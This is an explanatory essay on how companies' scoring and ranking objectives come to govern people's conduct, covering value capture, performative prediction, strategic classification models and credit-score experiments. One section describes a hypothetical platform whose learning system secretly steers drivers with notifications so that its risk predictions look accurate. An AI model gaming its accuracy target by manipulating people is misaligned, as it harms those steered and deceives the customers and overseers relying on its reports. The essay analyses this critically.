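# How commercial AI objectives come to govern users' behavior

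## How a business target can end up governing conduct

Companies use automated systems to score, rank and price the people they deal with, and people who know about a score often change what they do to improve it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's goal. Fitbit sells the device to get people walking, and presumably did not intend to influence whether they went to the opera.

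The vacation is a trivial example of a pattern that also occurs in loans, car insurance, social media feeds and chatbots. A company picks a number to improve for business reasons, users and customers adjust their behavior to it, and the number eventually works like a rule of conduct that nobody debated.

An objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to improve, such as the accuracy of its repayment predictions, an insurer's claims costs, or the time people spend in an app. Companies can seldom measure what they really want, so they use a measurable substitute, or proxy, such as clicks for satisfaction. Steering means changing what people do, rather than predicting what they would have done anyway. Behavioral governance is steering that works like a rule, in that it applies to many people, carries consequences, and is hard to avoid. A company has normative power when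 it can in practice set what counts as good or acceptable conduct, whether or not it writes a rule down.

### Incentives, exposure and access

An objective can influence users' conduct in three ways. The most familiar is through incentives, as people learn what the system rewards and do more of it. Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, argues that their effort depends on how difficult or expensive it is to present themselves differently, whether the change would affect their result, and how much the result matters to them. Someone with a secure job may neglect a LinkedIn profile, but someone looking for work in a field where employers search LinkedIn has a strong reason to maintain one.

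A ranking system influences even people who don't know it exists, because it determines what they see, and they read, buy and reply to what they see. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, point out that digital firms constantly test new features and layouts on their users to see what works best, nominally for the benefit of both the firms and the users.

Access is the channel in which a company charges some people more, offers them less or turns them away. *Seeing like a market* recounts how one of its two authors had a credit card refused at a gas station in a poor neighborhood of Oakland, California. The clerk blamed the location, and the card worked a few minutes later in Berkeley. Access does not always influence behavior. *Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance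 if the customer's house number included a letter, as in 10A. Hardly anyone will move house to avoid that charge, so it sorts customers without changing their conduct. When customers can change whatever raised their price, access also gives them an incentive to do so.

### When steering amounts to governance

Plenty of steering is harmless. As a working test, steering counts as governance when it has real consequences for the person, it covers many people, leaving is difficult, and no one is accountable for the standard, meaning that the people subject to it have nobody they can question, overrule or remove. Each condition is a matter of degree. The first three make steering work like a rule. The fourth distinguishes it from rules such as speed limits, which meet the first three conditions but are set by public authorities, and voters can remove the politicians responsible.

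The Fitbit fails the test, since the couple could have taken theirs off. US News & World Report magazine's law school rankings come much closer to passing. Nguyen draws here on work by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, American law schools pursued different missions: some leaned towards academic research, others towards corporate practice or serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to work out which suited them. The ranking formula rewarded mainly the grades and admission test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that stuck to an unusual mission dropped in the rankings, and donations and student interest promptly fell. Most schools adapted to the formula. They could hardly ignore the rankings because, as Slee notes, employers used them to pick graduates, so applicants used them to pick schools. The magazine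 had in effect settled what a good law school is, without using AI.

Steering is intended when someone at the company chose the conduct that the system rewards, and unintended when no one did. Fitbit intended people to walk more, but not to skip the opera. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) gives the example of Snapchat, a messaging app that ranks friendships. The company ostensibly meant the ranking to reflect how close two friends were, but Hamilton argues that it "ends up governing" friendships, as teenagers behave in whatever way earns a higher place. Unintended steering becomes intended once the company knows about the effect and keeps the ranking anyway, because someone has then chosen it.

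### Why companies start policing their users

Slee's essay explains how a company that wanted only good predictions ends up making rules. An employer might filter applicants by whether they have a degree. If able people find a degree easier to get than others do, only they will bother, and the filter goes on working without supervision. Economists call this incentive compatible. If a degree takes everyone the same effort, weak applicants get one too, and the employer can no longer use it to pick out the able ones. Applicants are then gaming the filter, because they get the degree it checks for without gaining the ability it is meant to detect.

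Slee argues that systems that classify people generally lose their value as people learn to game them, much as a degree can become worthless. To keep such a system accurate, its owner has to add rules about which responses to it are acceptable. Slee calls these rules guardrails, and they contain value judgments about how people should behave. Better prediction does not remove the need for guardrails, because companies use an accurate system for weightier decisions, which gives people more reason to try to influence their results. A pilot will therefore seem to work better than the full deployment, since few people bother to game a system that decides little.

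Slee's most striking case is children's video on YouTube. Producers learned by experiment what the recommendation system favored and made enormous quantities of it, some of it disturbing. In 2017, after an essay by the writer James Bridle drew wide attention to the videos, YouTube removed channels under its community guidelines for content that its own ranking had rewarded. Johnny Tanner, who ran one of the channels, said he had learned to "do whatever it took to please the algorithm" and could not find out what he had done wrong. Similarly, Airbnb did little to stop hosts from running multiple listings until New York City threatened restrictions, and then it expelled about a thousand of those hosts. Slee concludes that platform companies have a financial reason to keep the governing role but little reason to perform it well.

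These cases are telling, but Slee selected them, and the essay contains no count of how many commercial systems need guardrails and how many run well without them. The degree example also partly undercuts Slee's argument, because when the easiest way to improve a score is to do what the company wants, the company has nothing to police.

### Why people go along

A rule is easier to enforce when people think they deserve its consequences. The sociologists Fourcade and Healy argue that scores seem deserved because they appear to record only behavior, which people assume is chosen, so a score looks like a judgment of character. "Metrics become moral injunctions," they write: drive, but not too fast; eat, but stay healthy. Scores hide the role of luck, so if one person misses a payment after a bad month and another has a parent who covers the bill, the first appears to have chosen badly and the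 second wisely. Fourcade and Healy think this makes scoring hard to oppose politically. They acknowledge that their argument goes beyond the evidence, adding "Or so we claim" and describing what existed when they wrote as fragments of a possible future.

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, tested part of the claim. A nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults read about a car insurer and a lender that each planned to use 16 kinds of personal data. Respondents read that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every kind helped to predict insurance claims or missed repayments. They still rated some records of behavior as much fairer to use than others, which suggests that they did not regard every predictive record as fair grounds for a price. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair), the average ratings for car insurance were 4.07 for accident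 history, 3.98 for speeding tickets, 3.20 for hard braking and sharp turning, and 2.76 for credit scores. In their explanations, people looked for a logical link between the data and the outcome, and they objected to categories that lump morally different people together.

So Americans do not accept a score as deserved merely because it is based on behavior and predicts well. This counts against the strong version of the moral-desert account, but less against a weaker one. The survey was about whether companies' practices are fair, and Fourcade and Healy are at least as interested in how people feel when they see their own low scores.

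Nguyen's idea of value capture focuses more on how people reason about their own values, and it has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. A larger setting, often an institution, presents an explicit and usually simplified version of one of them. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that area of life. In a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over."

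Value capture is narrower than responding to an incentive. A law school dean may pursue a higher rank because donations depend on it, while privately thinking the ranking is foolish. In Nguyen's reading, the applicants were different because most of them seemed to care about the rank itself. Value capture also excludes using a metric sensibly as a tool, as when someone counts steps for a few months, considers whether their life has improved, and stops counting if it hasn't.

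Value capture is not obviously wrong, since many people buy a Fitbit precisely to be more motivated. Nguyen grants that it is often consensual and does not claim that it is always wrong. He objects that an institution's metric may not fit the person who adopts it. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, and they get them by dropping local detail. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only locals could say how large it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it more useful to a distant office but less informative about the land. A person who adopts an institution's metric takes on a value that already lacks local detail, and cannot adjust how the device or the ranking counts. This can happen without any bad intent on the institution's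 part.

If Nguyen is right, some people would keep pursuing a score even after the company withdrew it and its rewards ended. This is hard to confirm, because someone who has adopted a score as their own goal looks much the same from outside as someone pursuing it for the rewards. Nguyen's best evidence is that governments became intensely invested in their place on the United Nations' Human Development Index, although it brought them no concrete reward and the index's makers had published it with strong warnings that it was a gross simplification. Even this case is not conclusive, because prestige is a kind of reward. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) applies the idea to shopping, using a formal model in which even a rational consumer can go broke early once algorithms prompt impulse purchases. The model shows what would follow from such purchases but does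 not measure how many people make them.

### Power that a company has not used

Republican political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, gives a reason to worry even when nobody has adopted a metric or lost money. On this view, a person is unfree when someone else holds unchecked power over them, whether or not that power is used. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make. Hamilton applies this definition to feeds and advertising. He imagines a man shopping online for an engagement ring who uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. The man has changed his conduct because of what an advertising system could do, even though no one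 has interfered with him.

Hamilton rejects the suggestion that unhappy users should simply leave, because leaving is too difficult when email, documents and employment depend on the same companies, and because those who do leave still live under laws and politicians that other people chose partly under the influence of their feeds. Fourcade and Healy recount an experiment that illustrates how difficult leaving can be. The sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to keep her pregnancy out of commercial databases and paid in cash wherever possible. When her husband tried to buy $500 of Amazon gift cards with cash, the shop told him that the law required it to report excessive transactions of that kind.

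The domination argument doesn't depend on proof that a feed has changed anyone, so it isn't refuted by the research, some of which Hamilton cites, that has dispelled part of the alarm about social media algorithms. But the argument is broad, and Hamilton accepts that it could also apply to television and newspapers. Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automated decisions could reduce domination under the right conditions, because software has no will of its own and leaves less to an official's mood.

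Unintended steering is harder for a republican to object to. Pettit counts interference as unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and in the unintended cases nobody is attempting that. The republican can still object that the company has the capacity to change the ranking at any time, for its own reasons, without giving its users a say. This is why the working test should include accountability.

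### The objection that every price steers

A skeptic will say that all of this merely describes prices. When gasoline becomes more expensive, people drive less. The price is unelected, affects millions of people and is hard to avoid, yet it would be odd to call it a government. Nor is there a neutral alternative, since an insurer that charges careful and careless drivers the same encourages carelessness and makes careful drivers pay for it. A discount for safe driving lowers the driver's bill, reduces the insurer's claims and may spare a stranger a collision. A driver who dislikes the terms can choose another insurer. Robert Taylor argued in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) that competition restrains market power and in the limit eliminates it, so a well-functioning market protects people from domination as republican theorists themselves define it.

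Ordinary people seem to agree with this to some extent. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues surveyed 999 Dutch people and found that respondents thought insurance practices were fairer when they could influence the premium. However, they considered almost all the modern practices in the survey unfair.

Much of the objection is correct. The price of gasoline sets no standard of conduct, since good and bad drivers pay the same. A discount for safe driving does set one, but if only one insurer among many offers it and drivers can easily refuse it, the discount steers them without governing them. That changes when the alternatives disappear. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which every car insurer prices by tracked behavior, and bad drivers may find no policy they can afford. By then, the standard behind an optional discount would have become close to a condition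 of owning a car.

The working test does not determine whether such governance is good. Everyone might be better off if all drivers braked gently, and a standard can be sensible even if nobody is accountable for it. The test also sets no thresholds, so how large a surcharge counts as a consequence and how many rival firms count as a way out must be judged case by case. Nor does it cover Nguyen's vacationers, who could leave at any time but do not want to.

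The first problem is knowing whether a company has changed people's conduct at all. A lender whose predictions come true may have foreseen what borrowers would do or helped to bring it about, and its accuracy can be the same either way. To tell these cases apart, computer scientists have proposed measuring a firm's performative power, which is how far it could shift people's behavior by changing its algorithm.

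## Two models of when predicting turns into steering

Forecasts about people can change what those people do. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was bound to fail because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for predictions that change the behavior or data they are about.

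A forecast that changes behavior can still be exactly right. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose a lender charges more to a group it considers risky, which pushes some borrowers into default. Say the group's default rate is 10% plus half the rate the lender predicts. If the lender predicts 20%, then 20% default. The forecast matches the lender's records exactly, even though only 10% would have defaulted if the lender had predicted no defaults.

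The lender can end up there without meaning to. Suppose it first predicts that 12% of borrowers will default, and 16% do. It updates its model to predict 16%, and 18% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle near 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it best fits the data its own use has produced, and they compare the situation to an echo chamber. The lender can't learn from this data that a different prediction would have led to fewer defaults unless it tries one.

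### How far a firm could move people

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) starts from two ways a firm can lower its prediction error. The firm can learn, by fitting a model to the population as it is, or steer, by choosing a model whose use makes people's behavior easier to predict. For instance, a video platform might reward channels for consistency, which would make their audiences more predictable. A model's error after launch is its error on the old data plus any increase or decrease caused by its effect on people. Ordinary machine learning tries to reduce only the error on the old data.

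How much a firm can do by steering depends on its performative power, P, which the paper defines as follows:

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people who deal with the firm, and z(u) is the current data on a person u in that set, such as the hours they spend each week watching a certain kind of video. F is the set of rules the firm could adopt, such as different versions of its ranking algorithm. If the firm adopted a rule f from this set, the person's data would become z_f(u). The function dist measures the gap between z(u) and z_f(u), here the difference in hours, and E averages that gap over random variation. P is the average gap across everyone in U under the rule that makes this average largest. If the most disruptive ranking a platform could launch tomorrow would change viewing by an average of 20 minutes a week, then P is 20 minutes.

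A firm can have performative power without using it, as it can with domination in Hamilton's argument. But performative power, unlike domination, can be estimated. Because P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any single change gives a lower limit on it, and researchers have since done this in an experiment on search engines. The investigator doesn't have to know the firm's goals or identify its competitors, and identifying competitors is often the hardest part of an antitrust case against a digital platform.

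The measure is crude, though. The average can be small even when a few people's lives change completely, and the distance doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. P also can't be calculated until somebody decides which rules the firm could realistically adopt and which changes in people matter.

### Why a firm with little power gains little by steering

Write PR for a model's average error after launch, once people have responded to it. Call the model that the firm gets by fitting past data "learned", and the model with the lowest possible error after launch "optimal". Hardt and colleagues prove that

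PR(learned) ≤ PR(optimal) + 4·L·P

L is the most that the error on one person can change when that person's data change by one unit. If a platform predicts weekly viewing, measures its error in hours, and can affect only the viewing itself, L is 1. If P is 0.05 hours, or three minutes, even a perfect steering strategy can reduce the error by at most 0.2 hours compared with plain learning.

The 4 comes from applying a bound of 2·L·P twice. No rule moves people by more than P on average from where they are now, so the populations that result from any two rules are at most 2P apart, and a model's average error differs by at most 2·L·P between them. The learned model's error after launch is therefore at most 2·L·P above its error on the old data. No model, including the optimal one, has a lower error on the old data than the learned model, and the shift that the optimal model causes can lower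 its own error by at most another 2·L·P. A firm that can hardly move anybody faces nearly the same population whatever it does, so it can do little better than predict that population as accurately as possible.

The bound does not work in reverse, because a powerful firm may have nothing to gain from steering if its users are already easy to predict. A firm may also change its users' behavior a great deal for a tiny gain in accuracy.

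### What raises and lowers a firm's power

The paper explains where power comes from using strategic classification, a standard model in which people spend money or effort changing their data to get a better decision. These changes don't affect the outcome the firm is trying to predict, so people are gaming the system. Suppose a recommendation is worth $500 a month to a video producer. If no other site would pay anything, the producer will spend up to $500 a month on adapting to the algorithm. If a rival site offers $400, the producer will spend at most $100, because leaving would be better if adapting took more than that. A monopolist can therefore have considerable power, but only to the extent that its service is better than the alternatives.

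Personalization increases this power. With one cutoff for everybody, the firm moves only the people who are close enough to find the effort worthwhile. Those already above the cutoff don't need to do anything, and those far below it give up. A firm that can personalize the cutoff can set it as far away as each person is willing to go, which in the model gives the firm the most power possible.

Competition has the opposite effect, and the paper shows that two firms can be enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. If one firm demands more than its rival, people go to the rival, so both end up with the lowest cutoff they can set without a loss. This resembles the textbook case in which two sellers of an identical product undercut each other until neither has any control over the price.

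This market is highly idealized. The two services are perfect substitutes, people compare both rules and can switch without losing anything, a single number describes each person, and neither firm will accept a loss. Few users of a social network could switch so easily, since their friends would have to move too. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* questions how such models describe human behavior. If everyone were rational and perfectly informed, the population would respond to a new rule in abrupt jumps, which researchers often don't see in real data.

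Even if the zero-power result is taken at face value, people are still subject to the standard. Both firms in the model use the same cutoff, and people still make an effort to reach it, but neither firm can move them further by acting alone. If the firms colluded, they would have the power of a monopolist. In the hypothetical market where every car insurer prices by tracked driving, each insurer might have very little performative power while drivers had no way to avoid the industry's common standard. A regulator who measured insurers one at a time would miss this constraint on drivers.

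### Making predictions come true

A firm can also steer people after it has made its predictions. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a hypothetical ride-sharing or social media platform that wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by app use while driving. The platform predicts how much each driver in a sample will use the app in a week's time and gives the insurer the results. During the week, it sends more notifications to drivers who are using the app less than predicted and fewer to those who are using it more. By the end of the week, drivers labeled dangerous have become more dangerous, but the predictions look excellent and the insurer buys the product.

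Shmueli and Tafti work out when steering users reduces prediction error. That error normally has three parts: random noise in people's behavior, systematic error in the model, and error from training on too little data. Notifications can cancel the systematic part. If the model predicts that drivers will use an app for 15 minutes when they would otherwise use it for 12, notifications that add 3 minutes remove the error. A platform with a better model needs less steering. Steering can also make people more alike, which reduces the noise. It does little about the error from too little data, because a model trained on a small sample makes erratic predictions, so the platform would be pushing people towards erratic targets.

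The platform could end up manipulating drivers without anyone there planning a fraud. A data science team under pressure to show good results could tell a reinforcement learning system to minimize the gap between prediction and outcome. Such a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it closer to a goal, and it could learn to close the gap by changing how drivers behave. The insurer would have trouble noticing, because a randomized test of its own would spread the manipulated drivers evenly over both groups, cancelling out their effect.

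The scenario is fictitious, and Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that any platform does this. They do show that good accuracy figures cannot rule it out. The scores would perform worse on drivers the platform had not steered, so to keep its customer satisfied after the sale, the platform would have to keep steering everyone it scored.

### A designer who only wants to be accurate

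In Shmueli and Tafti's model, the platform secretly pushes people towards its predictions. The political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty study a designer who announces a classification rule and lets people respond. The designer wants only to classify as many people correctly as possible and doesn't care how they behave. People can change their conduct, not just their data, so the behavior the designer is trying to detect depends on the rule.

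The clearest example is in a preprint by Penn (2025), *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, which a later joint paper replaced. The example is abstract, but it could describe an insurer that gives a discount based on a noisy driving score, where complying means driving carefully. Each person knows their own cost of complying, and these costs are normally distributed with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 1. About 23% of people have a cost below zero, meaning they would rather comply even with no reward. The stakes, meaning the difference in value between getting the reward and being refused, are 5. Scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for people who comply and 0 for people who don't.

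A person complies if the cost is no more than the stakes multiplied by the increase in their chance of a reward. Suppose the designer rewards every score above −0.1. Complying then raises a person's chance of the reward from 54% to 86%. At stakes of 5, that increase of about 0.32 is worth 1.62, and 81% of people have a cost below that. The designer then classifies 79% of people correctly, and no other cutoff that rewards high scores does better.

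Now suppose the designer rewards scores *below* −1.4. Few people score that low, but 8% of those who don't comply do, compared with 1% of those who comply. Complying now reduces the chance of a reward, so only people willing to give up some of the reward to behave well still comply. Compliance drops to 13%. The designer refuses nearly everybody, which is usually correct because so few people comply, and accuracy rises to 80%.

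| Who gets the reward | Compliers rewarded | Non-compliers rewarded | Share who comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 88% | 69% |
| Scores above −0.1 | 86% | 54% | 81% | 79% |
| Scores below −1.4 | 1% | 8% | 13% | 80% |

Penn reports compliance and accuracy for the cutoffs of −0.1 and −1.4, and the other figures follow from the same formulas. The perverse rule is the most accurate one possible here. It is about one percentage point more accurate than the best ordinary rule, but compliance falls by 68 points.

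A population is hardest to classify when half of it complies, because the designer then has only the noisy score to go on. If nearly everyone behaves the same way, the designer can guess and usually be right. Without any incentive, only 23% of people would comply, so lowering the rate to 13% makes guessing easier. Fewer than 2% of the rewards go to people who complied, but this reduces the designer's accuracy only slightly because there are so few rewards.

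An insurer is unlikely to advertise a discount for its worst drivers, and a regulator or newspaper would soon notice if it did, so comparing the two ordinary cutoffs is more realistic. A designer who wants as many people as possible to comply should set the cutoff at 0.5, where a score is equally likely to come from someone who complied or someone who didn't. But 88% of people then comply, so most of those who score just under 0.5 have complied, and refusing them is usually a mistake. A designer who cares about accuracy lowers the cutoff to avoid these mistakes, which weakens the incentive and reduces compliance to 81%. *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance* (Patty and Penn, 2025) shows that the two goals almost always call for different rules. The rules can coincide only if exactly half the population complies at the cutoff that encourages compliance most.

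### Which objectives rule out the perverse rule

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, extend the result to designers with other objectives. They prove that the best rule always has a single cutoff and rewards either people who score above it or people who score below it. This holds even if the designer, like a university, can reward only a limited number of people.

They then ask which designers would never choose to reward low scores. A designer's objective assigns a value to rewarding or refusing someone who complied, and to rewarding or refusing someone who didn't. Their Theorem 2 sets two requirements. The designer must value each decision at least as highly when the person complied as when they didn't, and must not prefer to be wrong about both kinds of people. If an objective meets both requirements, a rule that discourages compliance is never the best choice.

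Accuracy fails because it scores 1 for refusing someone who didn't comply and 0 for refusing someone who did. The designer is therefore better off when the people it refuses have misbehaved. For each of the theorem's conditions, Penn and Patty construct a case where dropping it makes a perverse rule optimal. Accuracy as an objective gives no protection against discouraging good conduct, though this doesn't mean that every system trained for accuracy discourages it.

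A fairly small change would give that protection. In Penn and Patty's example, the designer wants to give a reward only when the person is sufficiently likely to have complied, and so gains nothing from a large crowd of people who are easy to refuse. An objective that values compliance for its own sake is also safe. An outsider could in principle check this from a written statement of the objective, without access to the model.

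Accuracy also has no fixed relation to honesty. When Penn and Patty let people cheat, by getting a score that looks almost as good with less effort than full compliance takes, the best rule can have two cutoffs. In one of their examples, the most accurate single cutoff leads 35% of people to cheat. A slightly more accurate rule refuses only a middle band of scores and rewards those on either side of it, which cuts cheating to 21%. Some people who would have cheated no longer do, because an honest low score now has a chance of a reward. In another example, a rule that raises accuracy from 87% to 88% induces 18% of the population to cheat.

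### What the second model takes for granted

People in the model know the rule and how scores behave, and work out what complying is worth to them. The designer knows how the burden of complying varies across the population, foresees the response, and sticks to the announced rule. Few companies meet all these conditions. Many keep their scoring formulas secret, and a person who doesn't know that low scores earn the reward can't respond to it.

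Foresight may be the easiest of these assumptions to drop. Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm can optimize for results after launch by running randomized tests. If it tries several rules, waits for people to adjust, and keeps the one with the fewest errors, it could unintentionally steer people away from good conduct without anyone there understanding why the rule worked. Penn and Patty (2023), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, similarly distinguish algorithms that change behavior deliberately, as when fraud detection deters fraud, from those that do it inadvertently, as when content ranking spreads misinformation. But most commercial tests are probably too short to detect slow changes in conduct, and neither model shows how often a real company would arrive at such a rule by accident.

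The stakes matter as much as the rule. If the stakes in Penn's example were 1 instead of 5, every rule that rewards low scores would be less accurate than refusing everyone. The designer gains from discouraging compliance only when the reward is large enough to change what many people do. Slee observed that companies use accurate systems for more important decisions, and on this model those are also the decisions where an accuracy target can cause the most harm.

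Companies that score people often also set the stakes, such as the size of a discount or surcharge. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) treats these stakes as part of the design. Two common statistical tests of fairness normally conflict when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who behave in a given way, such as repaying on time. One test requires equal error rates across groups, and the other requires that a favorable decision be equally reliable for each group. If people respond to incentives, a designer can remove the conflict by adjusting the stakes until the groups behave alike. But two people who receive the same decision may then face different consequences because they belong to different groups. Choosing rules for accuracy alone can be worse, because the most accurate rules may encourage compliance in one group and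 discourage it in another where complying is more burdensome.

How much this happens outside the models depends on whether people know what a score rewards and care enough to act on it. Penn's first example is the credit score, which may lead people to make themselves more creditworthy.

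## Credit scores and how households manage money

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay borrowed money. The best-known American version is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, which owns the formula. It runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower estimated risk. The formula uses records that lenders send to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders use the score to decide whom to accept and what to charge. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) cites research on people with scores between 600 and 700, in which every 10 extra points was associated with an interest rate about a third of a percentage point lower on a new credit card.

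Lenders were reluctant at first to use credit scores. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) reports that Fair Isaac offered its method to 50 banks and finance companies in the late 1950s and only one replied. Credit managers preferred to interview applicants and judge their character. Some lenders had their own points systems, which considered occupation, marital status and race. In one example, an applicant got 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being Black. Congress banned the use of race and sex in lending in the mid-1970s. Later scores, based on credit bureau data, also left out income and occupation, which made it easier to believe that scores measure people's behavior rather than their social position. Yet in 2007, 52% of Black Americans had scores in the bottom fifth of the distribution, compared with 16% of white Americans.

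### From inputs to instructions

Fair Isaac publishes approximate weights for the five kinds of information in its formula. Banks, newspapers and score apps have based advice on each kind.

| Input | Approximate weight | What borrowers hear |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Never miss a minimum payment |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Use only a small part of your card limits |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Start borrowing early and keep old cards open |
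| New credit | 10% | Don't apply for several loans or cards at once |
| Mix of credit | 10% | Have a loan as well as a card |

Much of this advice is sensible. Paying on time, for example, avoids late fees, which cost Americans more than $11 billion a year. But the advice departs from ordinary prudence in several places. A card payment counts as on time if it covers the minimum, typically 1% to 4% of the balance, so someone can pay only the minimum for years, pay a lot of interest, and still have a spotless payment history. An old card can help a score even if it charges an annual fee. Savings don't count, so someone who borrows to buy a car and repays the loan adds to their credit record, but someone who saves up and pays cash doesn't.

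Someone who never borrows may have no score. When Kiviat wrote, tens of millions of Americans had either no bureau file or one that was too thin or too old to score, including people who had repaid their debts long ago. A lender who relies on scores can't distinguish these people from bad risks.

People with long credit histories probably repay more reliably, and the scoring formula is designed to find such patterns. The problem comes when borrowers treat predictors of repayment as a list of things to do, because opening an account to create a credit history is not the same as having been reliable for ten years.

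Some lenders sell credit-builder loans to people who want to follow the advice to "borrow to build your credit." Typically, the lender keeps the money in a locked account while the customer makes monthly payments, and hands it over at the end, so the customer is paying for a payment record. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of one such loan by encouraging a random group of people to take it out. On average, the loan changed neither people's credit scores nor their chance of having one. Customers with no other loans did better, but those who already had a loan did worse, perhaps because they now had another monthly payment to keep up with.

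Another remedy is to include more kinds of payment in credit files. American scoring companies, lenders and regulators have worked since the mid-2000s to add rent, phone and utility bills. In Britain, the score app ClearScore now lets private tenants add their rent payments to their files at all three bureaus for free (Loc, 2026, *ClearScore launches free rent reporting to credit bureaus*). Tenants can then build a record without going into debt, and they also have a new reason to put rent ahead of other bills. Kiviat is skeptical of the campaign to give everyone a score, because having one doesn't guarantee access to safe and affordable credit, and a low score tends to attract the loans that get people into trouble.

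Lenders also don't want every borrower to follow the advice perfectly. Since the mid-1990s they have increasingly used scores to predict how profitable a customer will be, which is a different objective from predicting repayment. Kiviat quotes Raymond Anderson's textbook on credit scoring, which describes the ideal customer as someone who carries a high balance, occasionally misses a payment but doesn't default, and probably has a low bureau score. A borrower who does everything in the table is safe to lend to but may not be very profitable.

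### How borrowers learn the rule

For a long time companies resisted letting people see their scores. Fair Isaac worried that consumers who knew how the formula worked would game it and make it less predictive. At a congressional hearing in 2000, one member after another argued that people should see their scores, with an explanation, so they could improve them. California passed a disclosure law, and by 2003 Congress had given all Americans the right to see their scores, though not for free.

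Elected politicians therefore chose to turn a lender's prediction into an incentive for borrowers, but Fair Isaac still controlled the inputs and weights that determined what borrowers would respond to.

People learn the rule more directly from refusals. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that takes an "adverse action" partly because of someone's credit file, such as refusing a loan, an insurance policy or a job, must tell the person so and give the main reasons. People can use these notices to dispute errors and to see where they fell short, which is usually described in stock phrases that come with the score. Homonoff and colleagues list phrases that borrowers see next to their FICO scores, including "Number of accounts with delinquency" and "Proportion of loan balances to loan amounts is too high". The formula contains only a statistical association between high balances and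 missed payments, but the second phrase presents it to the borrower as a criticism with an obvious remedy.

The lesson isn't always usable. Among the student-loan borrowers whom Homonoff and colleagues studied, 34% saw a reason that concerned late payments, which they could do something about. Another 30% saw only reasons with no direct implication for action, such as the length of time they had held accounts. Kiviat adds that as scoring models draw on more data and become more complicated, companies find it harder to give a reason that anyone can understand. (European court rulings and the EU's AI Act now also bear on how companies score borrowers.)

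### An experiment with 400,000 borrowers

In June 2015 Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company, began showing customers their FICO scores on its website. Homonoff and colleagues used the launch to test whether seeing a score changes what people do. They studied 406,994 borrowers, whose average age was 25. About 90% of them, chosen at random, received emails saying that their score was available and how to view it. The other 10% received no emails but could still find their score on the website. Sallie Mae emailed most of the first group every quarter for two years, and the researchers used TransUnion's files to track how both groups managed their debts.

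After a year, 17.5% of the control group had been at least 30 days late on an account within the previous six months. The rate in the emailed group was 0.7 percentage points lower, a 4% reduction. Among the 326,609 people who kept receiving emails, that is roughly 2,300 fewer with a late payment. The emailed group's average credit score was 0.7 points higher than the control group's 676.

Those small averages include everyone who ignored the emails. More than half of the group opened none in the first year. About 21% looked at the score page, roughly 8 percentage points more than would have without the emails. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, the whole effect comes from that extra 8%. Dividing the average drop in late payment, 0.7 percentage points, by 0.08 gives a drop of about 9 points for someone who looked because of an email, which is about half the control group's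 rate. The same calculation gives a rise of about 8 points in the credit score, compared with the 10 to 15 points a score rises when a bankruptcy drops off the record.

The larger figures need more caution than the averages because an email from a lender might remind people to pay a bill even if they never look at their score. The calculation would then attribute the reminder's effect to the score. Homonoff and colleagues did find that adding a warning about the consequences of a low score, or a remark about other borrowers' behavior, made no difference, so the wording of the emails probably mattered little.

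The effect was strongest among borrowers whose credit could still get worse but also had a realistic chance of improving. Late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points among those who started with scores between 600 and 638, and by an average of 0.4 points among everyone else. Borrowers with scores below 600 were more often 90 days behind, and seeing a credit score doesn't help much with debts that late.

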